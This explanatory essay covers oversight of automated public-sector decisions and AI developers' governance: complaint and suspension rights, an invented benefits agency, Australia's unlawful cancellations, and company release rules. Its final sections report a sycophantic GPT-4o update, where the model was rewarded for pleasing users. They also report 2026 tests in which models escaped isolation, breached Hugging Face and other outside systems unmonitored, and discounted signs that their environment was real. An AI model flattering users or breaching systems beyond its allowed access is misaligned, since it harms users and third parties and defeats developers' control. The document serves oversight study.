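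Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human also takes part. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not entitle them to a new decision. Because it applies only to high-risk systems, people may be unable to rely on it before the rules for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027.

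Under Article 85, anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision but does not have to resolve the complainant's own case. Article 85 is therefore more useful for revealing a pattern, and Article 86 for contesting a single decision.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The change makes useful automation easier, but protection now depends more on people invoking the safeguards themselves. If only 4%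 of wrongly refused claimants ask for a human review, the right to one does not help the other 96%.

Since June 2026, the same Act has required organisations to make it easy for people to complain about the use of their data, for example through an online form, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Ministers can also require organisations to tell the regulator how many complaints they receive. The number upheld would be more informative, for the reasons above.

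In the United States, agencies reported a working appeal process for only 16 of their 445 high-impact uses of AI. None of these European and British provisions requires a deployer to send its complaint figures to someone who can stop the system, so the deploying agency has to create that duty itself.

### What visa applicants could learn in Canada

An organisation can publish a lot about a system without giving anyone a reason to contest. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort overseas visitor visa applications by complexity. The software can find that a routine applicant is eligible, but an officer still checks whether the person may enter the country. Only officers can refuse an application, and the department says officers do not see the system's rules or analysis.

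*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official account of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The department's impact assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree, and praised its transparency.

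The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums in September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read three groups about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. One person wrote about a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover. The friend had reported having C$1,500, but the reason given in the refusal letter was insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. Applicants traded guesses about how large a bank balance to show and whether a US visa would help.

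Das and colleagues describe three mismatches between the official account and applicants' experience. Auditors could examine how the model worked, while applicants had to guess at the criteria. The department presented its rules as uniform, but applicants suspected that nationality and place of application mattered. The assessment rated the effects as moderate and reversible, but people described delays that disrupted job offers and plans for a parent to help after a birth.

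The posts cannot show that the software caused any refusal or delay, because applicants did not know how it had sorted them and officers made the refusals. Reddit users are also not typical of all applicants, and the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts. The study is better evidence that a model experts can inspect does little to help someone with a vague refusal letter. It also suggests that some complaints may be missing from the department's figures, because an applicant who asks strangers on Reddit whether C$1,500 is enough may never ask the department.

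### Hearing from people who do not complain

Agencies can ask some of these people for help before the launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the US government recruit and train people affected by AI-driven decisions, and involve them in buying and setting standards for AI systems. The proposal is modelled on a Food and Drug Administration programme that brings patients into decisions about the design of clinical trials, the measures of a drug's success and the wording of labels.

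The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, would test the idea in its purchasing, and NIST, the standards institute, would test it in its own work. One argument for the proposal is that statistical definitions of fairness can conflict, and the people affected should have a say in choosing between them. Representatives at the benefits agency could also read the draft refusal letters, try out the complaint form and tell Nair which groups to watch.

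The proposal acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people only for show. To avoid this, the agency would have to pay representatives, give them the test results and record its answers to their objections in Adler's approval file. Even then, a representative who helped choose the product in January cannot know that the vendor changed it in June. Weiss should therefore also phone a random sample of people who did not contest their refusals, and ask whether they understood the letter and why they did not complain.

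## Suspension: who can stop the system and what happens next

After the vendor's faulty update, the invented agency wrongly refuses 30 more people every working day. If Grace Bello, who holds suspension authority, stops the system after two working days, 60 extra people will have lost their benefit, compared with 1,800 if she stops it after 60. She will learn of the fault from Priya Nair's audits or Daniel Weiss's complaint figures, but the extra refusals will continue until she suspends the system.

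In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (April 2026), Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues that US federal agencies are buying AI without deciding who may stop it. He writes that an agency may discover only once a system is in use that the assumptions behind its approval no longer hold. A policy on fairness or transparency gives little help to the official who first suspects this. Sidney wants someone in each agency to be able to halt or narrow a system's use without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. He also wants records of who approved the system and who chose to keep relying on it, and contracts that preserve the agency's right to intervene. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, he adds that an agency with a human reviewer still needs an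 official who can suspend the system.

Sidney offers no figures or cases. Federal rules already require agencies to stop high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards, but they don't specify who gives the order. A poll by ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security specialists, suggests that the problem extends beyond government. Of more than 3,400 professionals, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if AI caused serious harm. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed. Others in those organisations may know, and a security incident is different from a run of wrong decisions, but the respondents' work includes auditing and protecting such systems.

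### Choosing how much to stop

Bello has options between leaving the system alone and switching it off. The agency can agree on five actions before launch and match each to a trigger.

| Action | What changes | Example of a trigger | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Caseworkers decide all seasonal workers' renewals | Weiss upholds three complaints about seasonal wages in a week | Bello |
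| Send cases to humans | Caseworkers decide every case that the system would refuse | An audit of 400 files finds 17 or more wrongful refusals | Bello |
| Return to an earlier version | The vendor restores the version that Ruth Adler approved | The logs show a version she has not accepted | Bello |
| Pause | The system decides nothing and the fallback takes over | Lawyers warn that the decisions may be unlawful | Bello |
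| Retire | The agency stops using the system for good | Repeated repairs fail | Adler, after consulting the others |

Any caseworker can also hold back a single file that looks wrong. Adler decides whether to retire the system, because retirement is permanent and seldom urgent. A paused system does no further harm, so she has time to consult lawyers, caseworkers and the vendor.

Bello can also sign standing orders, such as one requiring IT staff to send all refusals to caseworkers as soon as an audit result reaches its limit, without waiting for her. If the alarm turns out to be false, she can reverse this the next morning. She still has to decide for herself how to respond to a lawyer's warning or news of a fault at another of the vendor's customers, because nobody can set a numerical limit for these.

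Going back to an earlier version helps only if the update caused the fault. If the agency is feeding the system outdated wage records, every version will make errors.

### Stopping a system that runs on the vendor's servers

Bello can suspend the system even though she cannot switch off the vendor's servers, because it affects claimants only through the agency's own software. That software sends the system cases and turns its answers into letters and payments, and IT staff can stop either step.

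IT staff can stop sending cases by revoking the access key that the agency's software uses to reach the vendor. This prevents new decisions, but refusals from earlier in the day may already be queued for printing or the next payment run, so staff also need a way to hold back the system's answers. If they hold the answers and leave the connection open, the model can keep processing cases without affecting anyone, and Nair can study its mistakes.

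Other offices may act on the agency's refusals too. A housing department might automatically end a rent subsidy when a benefit stops. IT staff need a list of these connections. Before launch, they should run a drill to check that a hold reaches all of them.

Restoring an earlier version is the only action that depends on the vendor, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the approved version available. It should also let the agency stop using the system without penalty. If nobody at the vendor can be reached, Bello can pause the system instead. The agency may also have to stop using the system if the company that built the underlying model withdraws it.

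### What the fallback has to handle

A thousand renewals arrive every working day whether or not the system is running. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to decide one from scratch, ten caseworkers can decide 300 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The other 700 pile up, so a five-day pause leaves a backlog of 3,500.

For renewals, the agency can continue existing benefits until somebody has decided the claim. Claimants then lose nothing through the delay, and the agency bears the cost. About 400 of each week's 5,000 claimants no longer qualify. If the benefit is $200 a week, paying those 400 for one more week costs $80,000. Lawyers should confirm before launch that the agency has the power to continue benefits in this way.

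Sending only the refusals to caseworkers takes much less effort. Even after the faulty update, the system refuses about 130 people a day. Checking these refusals takes about 33 hours, less than half of the 75 hours caseworkers have each day, provided they stop reviewing approvals.

Either way, the agency needs staff who still know how to decide a case. After two years of confirming the system's answers, caseworkers may have forgotten the rules, and those who knew them best may have left. Each caseworker could decide a few renewals every week without the system to stay in practice.

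### Deciding before the evidence is complete

By the time Bello is certain of a fault, it may have harmed hundreds of people. While she is still unsure, she can compare the expected harm of waiting with the cost of a pause. She should pause if

p × h × d > the cost of pausing

where *p* is the probability that there is a fault, *h* is the extra harm it would do each working day, and *d* is the number of working days needed to find out.

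Suppose Weiss receives 26 complaints in the week after an update, compared with the usual 20. In the agency's experience, one update in eight has a serious fault. The week after a faulty update brings 26 or more complaints about half the time, and the week after a sound one does so about one time in nine. Of 144 updates, 18 would be faulty, and 9 of those would be followed by that many complaints. The other 126 would be sound, but 14 of them would be followed by that many by chance. So 9 of the 23 weeks with 26 or more complaints, or 39%, would involve a real fault, and *p* is about 0.4.

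If there is a 40% chance that the system has a fault causing 30 extra wrongful refusals a day, leaving it running during a thorough five-day audit would lead to an average of 60 extra wrongful refusals (0.4 × 30 × 5). The actual number would be 150 if there is a fault and zero otherwise.

A full pause that costs $80,000 in extra benefits would avoid those 60 refusals at about $1,300 each. That price seems reasonable, because a claimant who waits eight weeks for a correction goes without $1,600 and may fall behind on rent. But sending only the refusals to caseworkers would prevent most of the harm for about 160 hours of staff time. Bello should therefore choose the mildest action that stops the harm, and she can take it on weaker evidence than a full pause would need. A full pause makes more sense if Nair has reason to doubt the approvals too.

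The estimates are the weak point. Caetano and colleagues concluded, partly from talking to risk and compliance staff, that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk whenever there is room for judgement. Someone who wants to keep the system running can argue that *p* is only 0.1, which cuts the expected harm from 60 refusals to 15. The figures are harder to adjust under pressure if Nair and Weiss record before launch how they will estimate them.

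The formula is also the wrong test for decisions that are probably unlawful, because the expense of stopping does not give an agency the right to keep making them.

### Cases already decided, and what to tell people

When Bello pauses the system, caseworkers take over the renewals still waiting, and IT staff hold back refusals that the agency has not yet posted. Refusals already in force take more work because staff have to recheck every one issued since the fault began.

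If Bello stopped the system after two working days, there would be about 260 refusals to recheck, which would take 65 hours at 15 minutes each. After 60 working days there would be 7,800. Rechecking those would take 1,950 hours, a year's work for one person, and some of the claimants would have moved or lost the documents they need.

Within days, the agency should tell people whose renewals are delayed that it has stopped the system, whether their payments will continue, and when to expect a decision. People whom the faulty version refused should get a different letter, saying that the agency is rechecking their case, that they don't need to do anything, and that their appeal deadline is paused. The agency should send this letter before it knows the cause of the fault, because by the time it does, some of them will have missed that deadline.

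### Why one person can stop the system and several must agree to restart it

Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being reachable on a Friday evening. If Bello needed the agreement of Adler and the head of IT to stop the system, the chance of reaching all three would be 34%. If Bello and her deputy, Ivan Petrov, can each act alone, the chance that at least one is reachable is 91%.

A mistaken pause is also easier to undo than a mistaken restart. If the agency pauses a sound system, it loses some money and time but can switch the system back on. If it restarts a faulty one, it wrongly refuses more people, and staff who have just heard that the problem is solved may be slower to notice. Restarting is less urgent than pausing because the fallback is already running, so the agency can wait for several people to agree.

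Clinical trials have long separated the people who want a study to succeed from those who judge whether it should continue. A *data monitoring committee*, or safety board, is a team of experts that reviews the data while a trial is running. It recommends whether the sponsor, usually a drug company, should continue, change or stop the trial (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). US regulations require a board only for certain emergency research, but the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), advises sponsors on when one would be useful.

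This precedent supports only half of the argument. A safety board is a group and can only advise the sponsor, so it is no model for letting one person suspend a system on a Friday evening. Researchers have good reason to consult several experts before stopping a trial, because if they end it early they may never learn whether the drug works. Pausing a benefits system causes no comparable loss. The board's work is more like a restart, in which people with no stake in the system's success examine fresh results before it affects anyone else.

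At the invented agency, Adler is accountable for the restart and signs a new risk acceptance. Before she can sign, Nair must confirm the test results, Bello must agree in writing that she could stop the system again, and a reviewer from outside the programme must find no serious gap in the evidence.

Nair's tests should include both cases the faulty version got wrong and 1,000 others, because a repair can introduce new errors. The agency could then restart with 100 renewals a day and return to 1,000 a day after two weeks without problems.

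### Australia's pause of benefit cancellations

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, unemployed people can lose their benefits if they repeatedly fail to complete required tasks such as job searches and appointments. A largely automated system that follows fixed rules supports the framework. Until April 2022, officials had to cancel a person's payment after a third failure in the framework's "penalty zone", unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials also had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate in that person's circumstances.

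The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) did not change the software or the procedures. When an official recorded that somebody had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment automatically, and the person lost four weeks' support.

#### Ten months from warning to pause

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its head, the Secretary, paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning.

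The Ombudsman found that the cancellations had been unlawful and the delay unacceptable. He was unsure whether DEWR should have paused them in September 2023, but thought it knew enough to do so once it had the draft advice. DEWR appeared to have left the risk with job seekers instead of bearing it itself. The Secretary acted before the final legal advice arrived in September 2024, and she could have done the same in March.

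The system made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people. If they were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of users of the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

#### What the pause left out

The July order covered only cancellations under one section of the law. Another 45 people wrongly lost payments through automated cancellations under a different section, which DEWR did not pause until 24 September 2024. It paused more provisions in March 2025. Temporary payment suspensions continued, and there were nearly 350,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to advocates' figures in the Australian Greens' *Greens call to stop all welfare payment suspensions*. Bello's order should therefore list every way the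 system can take away a benefit, including those she decides not to stop.

DEWR first mentioned the pause publicly in a statistics release on 28 November 2024, and had briefed the Ombudsman only the day before. By December 2025, 604 people had received about A$873,000, an average of roughly A$1,450 each. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people seeking more had to track down old records, even though the government had made the error.

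#### The restart

Simon Duggan, the current Secretary, set out conditions for restarting in August 2026. Paused powers would return only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with the law, he said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. He made the first stage depend on successful tests and better guidance for staff, and announced its date nearly 12 weeks in advance. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government had set aside A$44 million for repairs, largely to pay for human decision-makers.

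DEWR had reason to test carefully. In 2023 it fixed two software errors that had kept people in the penalty zone too long. The fixes created another error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people before the department found it in February 2024.

Two powers returned on 26 October 2026, and DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework* says the rest should follow in early 2027. One lets the department cancel payments to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that officials used this power more than 80,000 times in the year before the pause. The Centre and four other organisations, all members of DEWR's own advisory group, opposed the restart because the department had not answered their questions. A set of digital safeguards that Parliament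 had required in 2022 was still a draft. *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation that same month.

Duggan argues for restarting because his department must administer the law Parliament passed and cannot leave part of it unused indefinitely. But the Secretary could order both the pause and the restart, and the advisory group could only object. An independent reviewer with the power to withhold consent would have had to hear the group's questions before payments stopped again. That review would also have helped the public judge whether the safeguards were ready.

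### Why other organisations stopped using their systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers asked experts for examples, searched public documents and studied 12 cases in depth, including Michigan's MiDAS and Robodebt. Thirty-one of the systems were already in use at the time. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

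Several factors usually contributed to each decision.

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 stopped because of a government review or legal challenge. These figures may exaggerate the role of outsiders, because public documents would rarely mention a system that an official quietly switched off after a bad audit. Some organisations look for problems themselves. The German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of a predictive policing system it was trying out, and the review contributed to the state's decision not to adopt the system.

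*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against public and private systems, chosen partly because they were well documented. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using 16. In most of the 24 cases, an organisation that built or used the system chose to end it, sometimes quickly. Oregon had spent four years trying out software to predict child maltreatment, and decided to stop two weeks after a critical news story.

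Stops forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement. These cases suggest that organisations can stop a system quickly once they decide to, and that most of the delay comes before that decision. Neither study compares organisations that had named someone to make the decision with those that had not, so they cannot show how much time naming someone would save.

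Johnson and colleagues also found that most organisations never reconsidered the decisions their abandoned systems had already made. British exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they withdrew all the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

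### Two objections to a strong power to stop

A pause can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the invented agency used the same system, with the same numbers, for new claims, where there is no existing benefit to continue. A pause that prevented 60 wrongful refusals, each lasting eight weeks, would spare claimants 3,360 days without money. But if it delayed a week's 5,000 claims by seven days, the 4,600 people who qualify would together go without money for 32,200 days, almost ten times as long. Bello should therefore let the approvals through and send the refusals to caseworkers rather than pause the whole system.

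The same approach will not work for software that ranks reports of child abuse by urgency, because a low ranking can be as dangerous as a refusal and no part of the system would be safe to leave running. The agency would need enough trained staff on call to read the reports instead. If it cannot provide them, Adler should count that against the system when deciding whether to approve it.

The other worry is that Bello will misuse her power. She might stop the system to please a minister, win an argument with Adler or avoid blame for a minor error. Requiring a colleague's consent would prevent some of this but bring back the delay that the power is meant to avoid. The agency can check her decision afterwards instead. She could have one day to write down her evidence and reasons, and five working days to defend them to Adler, Nair and an internal auditor. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring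 committee in clinical trials* (2024) notes that safety boards should also keep minutes of all their meetings, which the Food and Drug Administration can request when the trial is over.

An automatic expiry date would also limit misuse, but a faulty system could come back on because a reviewer was on holiday. If the reviewers fail to meet, the matter should go to Adler's superior while the fallback continues.

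The reviewers should judge Bello by what she knew at the time. If she pauses the system whenever there is a 40% chance of a fault, six out of ten pauses will prove unnecessary, even if she follows the rule perfectly. The known cases mostly involve waiting too long, partly because inquiries investigate harm to claimants. Few people would investigate why somebody paused a system that had no fault, so needless pauses may be more common than the published cases suggest.

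## Who decides inside the companies that build AI models

Grace Bello can stop sending cases to a faulty model, but only the company that trained it can withdraw it from every customer at once. Long before any agency makes a decision about the model, that company decides whether to continue training it, whether its own staff may use it, and whether to release it. Someone at the company has to approve these steps, monitor the model, hear objections and be able to stop its training or use. However, the companies' own rules mainly address much larger dangers than a wrongly refused benefit.

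### Who approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the release decision to the chief executive (CEO) or someone the CEO designates. Before a release that might reach a dangerous level of capability, staff report on what the model can do and, where necessary, on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews this evidence and makes a recommendation. The CEO or designate then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. The CEO can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse the decision.

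OpenAI therefore avoids the mistake of leaving a decision to a committee. But the CEO is also responsible for the company's growth. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. This is like Ruth Adler, who approves systems at the benefits agency, choosing her own independent reviewer every year.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a *Risk Report* every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The procedure does not cover disagreements between the two. If each can veto the other, a risky release becomes less likely, although each may also rely on the other's judgment.

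Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. This extra check is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release as long as its rivals were no more careful.

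Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish after concluding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so employees may already be working with the model by then. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must review these deployment decisions and state whether they still seem reasonable.

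The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. It lists three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or", but does not specify which council must agree or who decides if its members are split. Google has since revised the framework, so the names of the councils may have changed.

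| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a release | Staff experts, through the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or the CEO's designate |
| Acts as a check | The board and the Trust, which must approve if marginal risk is central | The board, which may reverse the decision |
| Hears staff objections | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer | The company's channel for raising concerns |
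| Halts training | No separate role in the governance rules | Each senior reviewer of the run, under guidelines from September 2026 |
| Withdraws a public model | No separate role in the governance rules | The CEO or designate, alerted by the advisory group's chair in an emergency |

Employees at both companies can object to a decision more easily than they can stop it. Anthropic gives at least 200 of its employees the unredacted Risk Report, accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, and tells the board about those reports every quarter. At least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee can start an investigation this way but cannot delay a launch during the investigation.

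OpenAI has gone further for training than for release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs should each have a written safety case before they continue. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.) According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

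This resembles the restart rule at the benefits agency, where several people must agree before the system is turned back on. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The *Preparedness Framework* also leaves the CEO in charge of accepting risk, so the veto's strength depends on whether the CEO respects it. OpenAI has announced a rewrite that could settle this.

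### What outside rules ask of developers

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the roles described here. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, signatories promise to define who at each level of the company is responsible for *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

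The code separates four jobs: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management and the executive in charge of monitoring does not also run research or product development. That would keep Priya Nair's job separate from Adler's. The company does not have to tell the public who holds each job.

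OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how little information about who decides can reach the public. It summarises how the company meets both the EU code and California law, and its section on responsibility names two companies and one board of directors but no individual. It says a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but readers have to consult an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* to find out who approves it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several officers by job title, but as people who may propose amendments to it. OpenAI may have given regulators a fuller version.

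California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects staff who work on these risks when they report them, and requires an anonymous channel for them inside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require developers to tell anyone which person approved a release.

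OpenAI's summary document defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The faulty update at the benefits agency would fall far below those levels. It could wrongly refuse 1,950 people without anyone on the Safety Advisory Group hearing of it, so the agency has to rely on its own audits and its contract with the vendor.

The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before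 they know what the auditors should check. Starting early could help, since auditors need time to learn how a company works, but a company could also pick a firm that suits the standards it hopes for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after the new version turned out to be *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), published by OpenAI, describes the release and withdrawal in unusual detail.

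The update had done well in automated tests. OpenAI had also given it to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no test result to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". Its account uses "we" throughout, so nobody outside the company can tell who approved the launch or whether that person heard the testers' doubts directly.

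The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers, and then judged the model partly by users' reactions. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well on that test, much as a vendor's product does well on test cases the vendor has already seen.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored use of the model and read feedback, while users shared examples of its absurd praise. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The bad version had been in use for up to five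 days.

Five days is fast compared with the almost two years that Michigan's automatic fraud findings lasted. OpenAI had a working earlier version to return to, and it used a milder remedy while it prepared the full one. The fault was also easy to notice, because anyone who received a ridiculous compliment could see the problem and post it online. A wrongful refusal is harder to recognize as a fault in the system, because each claimant sees only her own letter.

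Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy, an extra trial stage with volunteers, and announcements of smaller updates. These changes give testers who have doubts more influence. The company also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, but did not say who would do so.

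### The 2026 tests that reached outside systems

Release procedures do little about harm that a model causes while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, and that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that four other services were also affected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and estimated in August 2026 that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

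The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on models that staff were already using and on its most advanced training runs, which it thought carried the highest risk. It had not monitored every other run in which a model could use tools, and one of the runs it missed was a test meant to find out how dangerous the model was.

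Other companies' tests went wrong for more ordinary reasons. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real systems. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta traced the error in a similar case to an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

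A monitor might have caught these failures sooner, but the first missing step was approval. Before each test, one person should have had to confirm that the model could not reach the outside world, and to refuse permission if an outside tester could not prove it. A release approver cannot fill this role, because release comes after testing. The *Preparedness Framework* does require safeguards during development, but only for models at Critical, its highest level of danger. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it announced the rewrite 11 days later. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough to give the model that rating.

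#### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then let workloads resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold. In its account of these decisions, OpenAI does not name anyone who made them.

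OpenAI also set time limits. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when unsure is a better default than waiting for proof, which took Australian officials almost ten months with the benefit cancellations.

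Because three teams share the duty, each may leave it to the others. The September guidelines reduce this risk because, as 卜's article reports, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, and also halts it if the control system fails. If the alert and the decision each take their full 30 minutes, the technical stop accounts for about 1% of the total time. Making it faster would therefore matter much less than making sure that somebody competent responds to the alert, which needs rehearsal. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had given safety drills a lower priority and put more effort into attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses, which tests whether a control works but not whether a tired manager will use it.

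OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Treating internal use as a separate stage is an improvement, because a model can do harm there even if it has no customers.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can now watch some of this work directly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

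METR's first results show that even narrow redactions can keep readers from checking much of the basis for a conclusion. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors.

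Despite the arrangement, METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company's own monitoring staff would have found it much harder to criticize the report in public.

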